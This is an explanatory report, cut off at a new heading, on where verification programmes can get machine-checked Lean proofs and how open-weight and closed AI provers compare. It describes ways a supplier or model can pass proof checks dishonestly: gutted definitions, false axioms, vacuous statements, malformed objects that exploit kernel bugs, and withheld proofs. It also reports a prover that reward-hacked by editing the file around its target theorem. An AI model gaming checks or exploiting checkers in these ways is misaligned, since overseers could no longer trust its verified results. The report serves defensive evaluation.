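# Open-weight provers and closed frontier models as sources of formal proofs

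## What does a verification programme need when it needs formal proofs?

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language exact enough for a computer program to check every step. Engineers have used formal proofs for decades to show that critical software does what its designers intended, and mathematicians have used them to settle arguments too long for a referee to check with confidence. Until recently people wrote almost all of them by hand, but AI systems now write most new ones. A verification programme, an organised effort to produce software or AI systems with checked proofs, therefore has to decide where to get its proofs. Some AI provers are files that anyone can download and run, while others belong to companies that rent them out or only publish their results.

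### A clamp and its proof

Take a controller that sets a valve. Some program computes a position `x`, and the valve must never go below `lo` or above `hi`. The usual safeguard is a clamp, a function that passes `x` through when it lies between the limits and otherwise returns the nearer limit. Robots depend on such functions: ROS's *Template Function rcppmath::clamp* is the documentation page for one in a widely used robotics library. Here is a clamp for whole numbers in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (software for writing proofs and checking them):

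```lean
import Mathlib

def clamp (lo hi x : Int) : Int :=
  max lo (min x hi)

theorem clamp_within (lo hi x : Int) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ clamp lo hi x ∧ clamp lo hi x ≤ hi := by
  unfold clamp
  constructor
  · exact le_max_left lo (min x hi)
  · exact max_le h (min_le_right x hi)
```

The definition of `clamp` is ordinary code. The two lines that begin with `theorem` hold the formal statement, the exact proposition to prove. The proposition is that for all whole numbers `lo`, `hi` and `x`, if `lo` is at most `hi` (the assumption named `h`), then the result is at least `lo` and at most `hi`. For software, the formal statement is the specification that the program must meet.

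The last four lines are the proof. `unfold` replaces the name `clamp` with its definition, and `constructor` splits the "and" into two goals. The first goal is that `lo` is at most the larger of `lo` and something else, which the lemma `le_max_left` proves. For the second goal, `max_le` reduces showing that a maximum is at most `hi` to showing that both of its arguments are. `h` proves this for `lo`, and `min_le_right` proves it for the smaller of `x` and `hi`.

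Without `h` the statement is false. With `lo = 5` and `hi = 3` the function returns 5, which is above the upper limit. The statement also ranges over every `x`, so nobody needs to know how the controller arrived at its number, and the guarantee holds just as well when `x` comes out of a neural network that no one understands. This is about the simplest useful proof one can have about an AI system: the network stays unexplained, and the proof covers the ordinary code around it. (It guarantees only what the statement contains, though. A function that always returned `lo` would satisfy it too.)

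The three lemmas come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. All three are already listed in *init.algebra.functions*, a page from an earlier version of the library. An undated count in the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* gives 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems, contributed by 588 people.

`unfold` and `constructor` are tactics, small programs that each build a piece of the proof. Tactics can have bugs, but according to Lean's reference manual these don't threaten the system's soundness, because every tactic must produce a term in Lean's core logic that is then checked by the kernel, a minimal program that only checks terms. A term is a proof object with every step spelled out, and the kernel checks it the same way whether it came from a tactic, a person or a language model. *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), gives this combination of a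 small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs as the reason Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics.

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three axioms, which Lean's manual lists as standard and benign. The kernel does not check whether the statement means what the engineer intended.

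### Why finding a proof is hard and checking it is cheap

The clamp proof takes a minute to read, but finding it means choosing at every line which theorems to apply, in what order, and to which quantities. Suppose a prover attacked the first goal by showing that `lo` is at most `x`, and then that `x` is at most the result. Both steps look sensible, but the first is false whenever `x` is below `lo`, and Lean raises no error when the prover chooses this route. With ten plausible moves at each step, a twenty-step proof is one of 10^20 possible sequences. Longer proofs also need intermediate claims that someone has to invent, because they appear nowhere in the statement. No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so a failed search may mean that the statement is false, or only that the search was too short.

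The proof term already contains every choice, so the kernel only confirms that each step follows. Its work depends on the proof it checks, not on how many earlier attempts failed. An independent kernel checks all of Mathlib in 36.8 minutes, according to Lean Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, a results page from a public test of Lean kernels.

In an extreme case in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. He had described months of work on it with Anthropic's model Claude, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he said the proof would be far too long on paper for any human to check. The Lean and Mathlib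 communities certified the result the day after the release in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had gone through the proof. The checking used a good deal of donated computing, but it took about a day, compared with months of work to produce the proof.

The same imbalance appears outside Lean. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British public programme on verified AI, applies it to neural certificates, which are much harder to find than to check. A neural certificate is a compact mathematical object, found by training, whose existence implies some property of a system, such as the stability of a power grid under a neural controller.

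### Why one proof is never enough

Making a machine safe takes more than a theorem about one function. The clamp theorem assumes that `lo` is at most `hi`, so the project must also prove that this holds everywhere the program relies on the theorem. Other lines of code need proofs that an index stays inside its array, that a sum does not overflow, or that a loop preserves some property on every pass. Each formal statement that the project has to prove is called a proof obligation. When a tool generates it from program code, engineers also call it a verification condition.

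Such tools produce thousands of verification conditions, according to a talk by Lean's developers on the state of the project. Aeneas, for example, translates Rust programs into Lean, where engineers can state what the code should do and prove that it does so. One target is the Rust implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The main theorem may still be short, with most of the work in proving the lemmas that support it. A general AI model converted zlib, a common compression library, into Lean and proved it correct. The theorem that the developers show fits in four lines: for any data within a size limit and any compression level, compressing and then decompressing returns the original data.

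Then the code changes. Suppose an engineer rewrites the clamp with branches, in the style of the robotics library:

```lean
def clamp (lo hi x : Int) : Int :=
  if x < lo then lo else if hi < x then hi else x
```

The theorem is still true as stated, but its proof breaks because it uses facts about `max`, which the code no longer contains. Somebody has to write a new proof. Here `unfold clamp` followed by `split_ifs <;> omega` works. It takes the three branches one at a time and passes each to `omega`, which Third Bit describes as a decision procedure for linear arithmetic, meaning sums and comparisons of whole numbers. In a large program, a single edit can break many proofs, and few of the repairs fit on one line. Microsoft's engineers face this with SymCrypt, the company's core cryptographic library. They verify it through Aeneas while colleagues keep optimising the code for new processors,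 so the proofs have to be updated too.

Before AI, the labour of proof limited what anyone could verify. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, whose verified components withstood sustained attack by testers, even on a manned helicopter. But she adds that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. There are signs that AI is changing this. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, which checks how programs share memory. Claude handled the proof repair and the routine cases. According to Lean's developers, the 39,000 lines took 27 working days, against an estimate of five to six months without AI, though new proof strategies still required human insight. This is one project and the comparison rests on an estimate, but it indicates that a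 programme needs a supply of proofs that lasts as long as the software does.

### Who supplies the proofs

A supplier is any AI system, or its owner, that delivers candidate proofs to someone who will check them.

Open-weight provers are models trained to write formal proofs, and anyone can download their parameters. DeepSeek-Prover comes from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, Goedel-Prover from a Princeton-led group, Kimina-Prover from Project Numina and the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, and Leanstral from the French company Mistral.

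Companies also build closed systems specialised for formal proof, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph. These companies do not release the parameters, and customers can use the systems only through an interface, if at all.

General models, which do many things besides proof, include closed models such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT and open-weight ones such as DeepSeek V4. To write long proofs, a general model needs a harness, the software around it that runs Lean, returns the error messages, searches the library and splits up the work. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from August 2026, gives an idea of how much a harness can do. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the model worked largely autonomously for 11 days. A system called Prove2Me kept a shared graph in which each node held one theorem statement,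 and its proof once one had passed. At the end, Anthropic counted 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean.

These classes overlap. Specialised provers also use harnesses, and a company's prover may contain a general model made by someone else.

### What "open" covers

People often call a prover open when only one part of it is open: the weights, the training data or the harness. The weights are the model's parameters. Anyone who has them can run the model on private machines, keep using it after its maker stops supporting it, and train it further on proofs from a particular codebase. The training data are the statements and proofs the model learned from. Outsiders who have them can check whether they include benchmark problems, or try to reproduce the model. The harness is ordinary software that anyone can read and modify if its owner publishes it.

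A laboratory can release any of these and keep the rest. Many open-weight models have secret training data. An open harness may do nothing except send requests to a closed model, so a programme that adopts it can read the harness code but still depends on the model's provider. A downloaded prover may fall short of its published results if the laboratory did not release the harness that produced them.

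### How developers measure provers

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved when the system may make k attempts at each and needs only one proof that Lean accepts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A prover with a 2% chance per attempt will solve the problem about 48% of the time when k is 32, so a score means very little without its k.

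Pass@32 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. This is a realistic measure for formal proofs because the kernel can identify a valid proof automatically, so a programme can achieve the same result for at most 32 times the price of one attempt. For most other AI output, the measure would overstate the model's usefulness, since somebody would have to pick out the one good answer. The measure is less suited to agents, because one "attempt" by a general model in a harness can run for hours and include hundreds of failed compilations. In that case, the tokens, hours or money behind a score are more informative than k.

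Three benchmarks recur in the comparisons between suppliers:

- miniF2F contains 488 school-level mathematics problems, from routine exercises up to the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- PutnamBench contains several hundred problems from the Putnam competition, a yearly contest for undergraduates in North America.
- VERINA contains 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with a description, code, a specification and tests.

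### What a programme wants from a supplier

A verification programme first needs a model that can prove the programme's own obligations. Two of the three benchmarks above consist of competition mathematics, but a proof about a cryptographic routine may require only careful use of hundreds of definitions that the model has never seen, and no clever idea. A programme therefore learns most from a trial on its own code.

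The price that matters is the total cost per accepted proof, including failed attempts and later repairs. A cheap model that needs a thousand attempts can cost more than an expensive one that needs three. The programme also needs access to the system on terms it can accept. Some suppliers have waiting lists, some exclude certain countries or uses, and some projects cannot send their source code to another company's servers.

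A verification programme needs to be able to repair its proofs for as long as the software is updated, which is easy to overlook in a pilot project. Software may need verified updates for fifteen years, and a company may withdraw a model, change its behaviour or raise its price at any point in that time. Existing proofs would remain valid, but the programme might struggle to repair them after the next change to the code.

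Finally, the programme needs independence from its model supplier, which matters most when the programme's subject is AI. A public body that uses an AI company's model to verify that company's software depends on the company to keep the service running. It may also have to show the company its specifications and unfinished proofs, including the obligations that nobody has yet proved.

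## If software checks every proof, does it matter who wrote it?

Anyone can check a claimed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors. If the product is right, it doesn't matter how the factors were found or whether the person who supplied them is trustworthy. The case for accepting formal proofs from any supplier rests on the same idea. A programme can run the kernel on every file it receives and keep those that pass, regardless of who or what wrote them.

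Lean is more complicated than multiplication, though, so the argument depends on several conditions. The programme has to fix the formal statement beforehand, and that statement has to match what the engineers mean. The proof may use only axioms that the programme permits. The kernel has to be sound, meaning it never accepts a proof that breaks the rules of Lean's logic. The check also has to run where the supplier's code can't interfere with it. If all these conditions hold, an accepted proof is valid whoever wrote it. A supplier who wants to cheat has to break one of them, as does a model that has learned in training to get past the checker by any means.

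Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This classification is a precaution and does not imply malicious intent.

### Why compiling is not enough

Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. An engineer working on her own code needs nothing more. But the ticks mean only that the theorem holds under the file's definitions, and in a supplier's file the supplier wrote those definitions. A supplier that could not prove the clamp theorem might shorten the function to `def clamp (lo hi x : Int) : Int := lo`. The theorem would read exactly as before and would be true, but the valve would never leave its lower limit.

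Or the supplier could add an axiom:

```lean
axiom limits_ok (a b : Int) : a ≤ b

theorem clamp_within' (lo hi x : Int) :
    lo ≤ clamp lo hi x ∧ clamp lo hi x ≤ hi :=
  ⟨limits_ok _ _, limits_ok _ _⟩
```

This version of the clamp theorem is false because it omits the assumption that `lo` is at most `hi`. Lean compiles it anyway, because the axiom `limits_ok` states that every whole number is at most every other. As Lean's *Axioms* notes, false axioms undermine every proof that uses them, but Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on. The command `#print axioms` would list `limits_ok` here. It also shows when a proof depends on `sorry`, the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. The blue ticks can appear next to a theorem even when a lemma it relies on contains nothing but `sorry`.

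Some Lean tactics, such as `bv_decide` for fixed-width machine arithmetic, run compiled code and record the answer as an axiom. Lean's manual describes this as generally trustworthy, but external checkers can't confirm the answer because they don't have Lean's compiler. Software verification programmes should decide whether to permit these axioms before ordering any proofs, since a ban may rule out the easiest way to prove a fact about a cryptographic routine.

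A Lean file is a program, and parts of it run while Lean builds it. That code can do anything the user can do on that computer. It can add theorems to Lean's records without the kernel checking them, or change the notation so that a familiar line means something else. A tool called lean4checker detects unchecked theorems by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. It does not compare the theorem with the one the programme ordered, and it assumes that the stored files are well formed.

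### What SafeVerify and Comparator compare

*SafeVerify* and *Comparator* both take two files as input. The programme writes the first, which contains the definitions and the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The supplier returns the second, with the proof filled in.

SafeVerify replays compiled versions of both files through the kernel. Each item in the programme's file must have a match in the supplier's file with the same name, kind and type, and complete definitions must also have identical bodies. The shortened clamp fails this test. SafeVerify also rejects submissions that use any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The official leaderboard of PutnamBench has used SafeVerify for some submissions, and special versions can recheck the solutions that the makers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Seed Prover published. Outsiders can do this without access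 to the models because they need only the proofs.

In January 2026, Hanson posted an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). The file contained a malformed object that caused the kernel to accept the proof. Both tools load Lean's compiled files straight into memory, including any malformed objects. SafeVerify's developer had a fix within six hours. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied that similar tricks were almost certainly possible and that the only consistent defence was not to load compiled files at all.

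Comparator follows that rule. It builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can access on the machine, and exports the result as text. It then checks that everything the theorem's statement refers to is the same in both files, that the proof uses only axioms on the programme's list, and that the kernel accepts it. Hanson's object was lost in the conversion to text, and his proof failed. Users can also switch on a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in the language Rust.

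The guarantee holds only if the programme controls its own file and everything that file imports. The programme must also not have compiled the supplier's file on that machine earlier, because the supplier's code could have altered the programme's statement. Finally, the sandbox must be secure. It has a known weakness, and Comparator's documentation prescribes a command to work around it until a fix arrives in Linux 7.1.

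Keeping a statement's meaning fixed also requires keeping the library version fixed, because the same text can become a different claim if the library changes a definition between versions. In *Lean Eval*, a public benchmark, trusted authors write the statements, and a problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution. The benchmark supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Its automated tests check that every statement compiles on both, but not that it means the same thing on both.

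Neither tool can do as much when the programme leaves a definition to the supplier, for example when it asks for the function as well as the proof. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The supplier has to fill in an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answers are "true" and "false", but a supplier could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. The documentation therefore calls for an additional reviewer, possibly a human, whenever the supplier fills in a definition. This will be the normal situation in software projects where AI writes the code too.

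### The kernel bugs of July 2026

All of these tools finally rely on a kernel, and Lean's developers had to repair theirs twice in one week.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug, number 14484 in Lean's issue tracker, with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's release note, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, explains that a malicious program inside a proof file could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so proofs checked with it were safe from this bug.

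Bug 14576 was worse because it worked even against Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance and free of `sorry`. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows, and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later.

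In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), attributes the bug to a programming error and finds no flaw in the underlying theory. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested data type, it built a simplified copy that dropped unused parameters, so it never checked the arguments supplied for them. Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the bug, because Lean's front end catches the bad term first. An attacker has to write a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel.

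Nanoda did check the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a name elsewhere in the proof term. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar's file filled the skipped spot with an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, so a single proof got past both kernels. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

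The usual argument for a second kernel is that two separately written programs rarely make the same mistake. If each kernel accidentally accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and the errors were unrelated, both would accept about one in a million. A second kernel gives less protection against an author who searches for a bug in each and builds one proof that exploits both. De Moura still concludes that independent checking works if users keep both kernels up to date, since the attack needed two bugs. A programme should also rerun its archive of accepted proofs after every kernel repair, which takes little computing time for most projects.

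The kernels are not fully independent of one another. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion of a public test suite for kernels, Breitner (2026) counted five in February 2026, of which three were complete: Lean's own, nanoda and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean. Carneiro had ported lean4lean's handling of data types from the official kernel, and copied the same bug with it. He is also proving that lean4lean follows Lean's theory, but the proof did not yet cover that part. De Moura says that finishing it would have exposed the error. Breitner also noted that the kernels have no clear specification beyond the behaviour of the official one, so developers have little else to follow when they are unsure what a kernel should do.

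More such bugs will probably turn up, because AI has made them much easier to look for. Tristan Stérin had already used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in March 2026 to search for bugs in Lean and in Rocq, an older proof assistant. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and he found several more mistakes. The developers fixed them all, and nanoda had caught every one. So far the searches have made the kernel safer. But the companies that sell proofs also have some of the best tools for finding ways to fake them, and they have no obligation to report the bugs they find.

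After the July bugs, some people proposed that Lean restrict the programs a proof file may contain. De Moura rejects this as a basis for soundness because an attacker can write compiled files directly or modify memory, so the kernel has to reject bad terms by itself. The people running a programme may still want to refuse files that contain such code as an extra precaution, and few proofs about ordinary software should need it.

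### Does the statement say what the engineers meant?

Suppose now that the kernel is perfect. One engineer writes the valve's lower limit in percent and requires it to be at least 10. A colleague writes the upper limit as a fraction of full opening and requires it to be at most 1. Someone collects their assumptions into one theorem:

```lean
theorem clamp_any (lo hi x : Int) (h : lo ≤ hi)
    (hlo : 10 ≤ lo) (hhi : hi ≤ 1) :
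    clamp lo hi x = 1000 := by
  omega
```

According to the theorem, the valve always moves to position 1000, and Lean accepts the proof. But no numbers satisfy all three assumptions, so the theorem is true only because it covers no cases, and the same proof would work with any other number in place of 1000. The proof uses no unusual axioms and exploits no bug. Comparator would pass it because the contradiction is in the programme's own file. The mistake is easy to spot among three assumptions on adjacent lines, but it might not be among forty spread over several files.

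The remedy is to also ask for a proof that at least one set of values satisfies all the assumptions. In the original clamp theorem, `lo = 0` and `hi = 100` satisfy them. No supplier could provide such a proof for `clamp_any`.

A statement can also be true and useful but too weak. The original clamp theorem allows a function that always returns `lo`. To exclude it, an engineer might add a second theorem, that the function returns `x` unchanged when `x` is within the limits. This still allows a function that returns `lo` whenever `x` is outside the limits. If a controller then requested slightly more than the maximum opening, the valve would move to its minimum. The engineer therefore needs a third theorem, that values above `hi` give `hi`, and strictly a fourth, for values below `lo`. No kernel can supply a missing requirement, because it appears nowhere in the file.

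Gaps also remain around the code that the theorems cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the compression library that AI had converted to Lean and proved correct. The agent, which did not know that the code carried proofs, ran more than 105 million tests and found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did crash the part that reads archive files, which had not been verified, and it found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends. Because both bugs were outside the proofs, the result is as much evidence for verification as against it.

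Experts also disagree about statements they have had years to study. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, for example with the speed growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's proof constructs such a breakdown using an outside force on the fluid. The wording of the prize problem allows this, but many mathematicians care more about a fluid with no outside force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, therefore describes the proof as apparently eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole, and the kernel cannot settle that dispute.

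### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes result as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, OpenAI says about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to get the result, and formalising and checking it took another 17. On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that in at least two places the code proves something different from the paper.

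The first is a lemma about undoing a derivative. Given a smooth function F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), the lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the function whose derivative in a fixed direction is F. In the paper, a bound on m + 4 derivatives of F is enough. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Both proofs split F into waves of frequency k. Undoing the derivative can enlarge each wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, which uses up one extra derivative. The paper uses three more to make a sum over all frequencies converge, while the Lean proof calls a general lemma that uses four. The Lean result is therefore weaker than the paper's, but it was evidently strong enough for the final theorem, which Lean accepted.

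The second difference is in the bound on a pressure term, a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations must coincide. The paper bounds the term by the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also involves how steeply that difference varies in space. To prove its bound, the paper uses a published theorem about an operator, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact, perhaps because the theorem would have been laborious to formalise.

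In a smaller example from the same work, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 this product is −1, but the polynomial is 1.) They asked for the argument in Lean. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A system that revises its Lean code until it compiles will repair or replace a faulty argument, and either counts as success. The compiled proof therefore doesn't show whether the original argument was correct.

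The researchers accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that they noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI's explanation is that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it would mean that nobody has checked the published argument by machine, which is the main point. Such comparisons need not always take weeks. When the researchers directed GPT-6 Astra to the two passages, it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes, though people still had to confirm its descriptions.

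Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical text, as a faithful translation must, is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This result is about texts in general, so an engineer can still read a four-line theorem about a valve and see that it's right. A programme can also avoid much of the difficulty by writing its specifications in Lean from the start.

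For software, the theorem usually matters more than how it was proved, so a different proof does no harm. But the prose around the theorem may misdescribe it. If a supplier reports that a controller tolerates a four-millisecond delay and the Lean theorem covers only three, an assessor who reads only the report will approve the controller for a delay that nobody has verified. Assessors should therefore work from the Lean statements.

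### What a supplier still controls

Software can check only the proofs it receives. If a supplier returns nothing for an obligation, the programme can't tell whether the supplier failed to find a proof or found one and kept it. OpenAI says that its model has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another of the Clay problems, but Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. A software supplier could likewise discover that an obligation is false, which usually means a bug in the code, and not report it, perhaps because the bug is in its own product. One partial defence is to ask the supplier to try to prove both each statement and its negation, and to send any obligation for which it returns neither proof to a second supplier.

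Suppliers also decide when to release proofs and how many. In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers at once, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A kernel can check proofs in that quantity quickly, but someone still has to read the statements, and people can't do that quickly.

The proofs may also be very hard to read. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, says that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans", although mathematicians believe the proof is correct. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and a colleague produced a related proof with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Lean verified it, but Buckmaster called it "AI slop" and meant to rewrite it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution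 for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026). A verification programme can use a hard-to-read proof as it is until the code changes and someone has to repair the proof. If no engineer can follow it, the programme will probably need an AI system again, quite possibly the same one.

A supplier has the most influence through the statements to be proved, if it writes them. When it writes both the specification and the proof, the proof can pass every check even though the specification is too weak. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a model rewarded for completed proofs has an incentive to write statements that are easy to prove. If a programme keeps only one task for its own people, it should be reviewing the statements.

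Whether an accepted proof is valid doesn't depend on whether the model that wrote it is open or closed, because SafeVerify and Comparator check only the submitted file. If the checks are the same, a model trained to deceive is no more dangerous behind a company's interface than on the programme's own computers. The statements being proved need the same review in both cases.

Even when software checks every proof, the supplier of a closed system still controls the search. With an open-weight prover, the programme runs the search itself, so it sees every attempt, decides when to stop, and knows that nobody has withheld a finished proof. It can also try again with a larger budget, or train the model towards proofs that its engineers find easier to read. A customer of a closed system has to rely on the supplier's account of how hard the system searched.

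## How do open-weight provers find proofs?

An open-weight prover is a language model that writes a proof one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The user supplies a formal statement, the model writes Lean code, and Lean accepts or rejects the result. If Lean rejects it, the user can run the model again and will get a different attempt, because the model picks each token partly at random.

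Earlier provers built a proof one tactic at a time. The model proposed a tactic, Lean ran it, and a search program chose which partial proof to extend. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this takes a lot of computing because the model has to evaluate so many partial proofs. The best-known open-weight provers of 2025 write the whole proof in one go, and they differ in quality mainly because of their training. The models of 2026 use the same approach with additions.

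### The common recipe

Developers start from a language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek's own general model, which has 671 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues used two much smaller models from the Qwen3 family, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The model then needs statements to practise on, far more than people have ever written in Lean. Most come from autoformalisation, where another language model translates textbook and competition problems into Lean. Lean does not check whether a translation keeps the original meaning. Lin and colleagues report that people who checked a sample from an older dataset found that over 80% of the unsolved problems were bad translations. Lin's group therefore trained a new translator, and kept a statement only if Lean could read it and a language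 model judged that its meaning matched the original. The new translator produced acceptable translations of 228 out of 300 competition problems, against 161 for the Kimina team's translator. A bad translation does less harm here than in a verification project, because the prover can still practise on it if it is true, and only wastes some attempts if it is false.

The next step is expert iteration. The prover attempts every statement several times, Lean identifies the valid proofs without human marking, and the developers train the prover on them. The improved prover then tries the statements that are still unsolved, and the cycle repeats. The first round needs a model that can already prove some statements, and developers often use an existing one. Lin and colleagues started from proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Goedel-Prover-V2, which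 made two attempts at each of 852,641 translated problems and found valid proofs for 239,824, or 28%.

Expert iteration can turn a proof that the model finds once in fifty attempts into one that it finds regularly. But the model learns nothing from a problem that it never solves. Most of the individual provers' additions to this method are ways to get valid proofs for problems that the model previously couldn't solve.

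The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for proofs that Lean accepts. In each training step of DeepSeek's version, the model attempts 32 proofs for each of 256 statements. A proof scores 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each proof's score with the average for the same statement. If 4 of the 32 pass, the average is 0.125, so each valid proof is 0.875 above average and each failed one is 0.125 below. Training makes the choices in the above-average proofs more likely and the choices in the others less likely. Some versions also rescale these differences. If all 32 proofs fail, or all pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that statement, so developers select problems of medium difficulty. Lin and colleagues kept those that the model solved at least once but at most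 75% of the time, and Leang and colleagues kept those that it solved in one to five of eight attempts.

Reports differ on how much reinforcement learning adds. Lin and colleagues found that success on a single attempt kept rising during this training, while success within 32 attempts levelled off unless the model could also correct its errors. Leang and colleagues saw only modest gains, which they attributed to the quality of their earlier training data. Their run was also short, with one pass through the problems and eight attempts at each, so a longer run might have added more.

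### A loophole in the reward

A model trained with reinforcement learning will exploit gaps in the check that rewards it. This happened when the Chinese company Meituan trained LongCat-Flash-Prover, released in March 2026. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that the success rate on training problems shot up around step 80. The check compiled each file and confirmed that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem.

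They wrote a stricter check that parses the whole file and looks for ways of cheating, and tried it on 1,024 training problems. The cheating model passed the old checks on 999 of them and the new check on 286. They then fixed the reward and resumed training from step 80. The repaired model passed the old checks on only 702 problems but the new check on 499, so choosing between the models by the old checks alone would have meant picking the worse prover.

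Published scores deserve some suspicion for the same reason. Leang and colleagues count a proof as correct if it compiles without placeholders and contains the target statement word for word, which is close to the check that Meituan's model learned to get around. This doesn't mean that Pythagoras-Prover cheats, but a programme should run the proofs through Comparator before relying on such a score.

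### Reasoning in words before writing Lean

Kimina-Prover was among the first open-weight provers to write long passages of informal reasoning, mixed with fragments of Lean, before the final proof. According to Ren and colleagues, the Kimina team taught it to do this by collecting finished formal proofs with their informal counterparts and having general models reconstruct the thinking that might connect the two. A preview version with 72 billion parameters solved 68.9% of miniF2F's test problems within 32 attempts, and its successor later in 2025 solved 84.0%. The successor reached 87.7% with 1,024 attempts and 92.2% with further reinforcement learning at test time, though Lin and colleagues list the budget for the 92.2% result as unknown.

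DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can work with or without informal reasoning, depending on the prompt, so Ren and colleagues could compare the two modes in the same model. With 32 attempts per problem, reasoning raised the large model's miniF2F score from 73.8% to 82.4%. On PutnamBench, it raised the number of solved problems from 9 to 22 out of 658.

Reasoning also makes each attempt about nine times longer, averaging 6,752 tokens instead of 762, but using those tokens for extra attempts without reasoning would solve fewer problems. On miniF2F, 1,024 attempts without reasoning use about 780,000 tokens per problem and solve 76.7%. The 32 attempts with reasoning solve more and use only about 216,000 tokens per problem.

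### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

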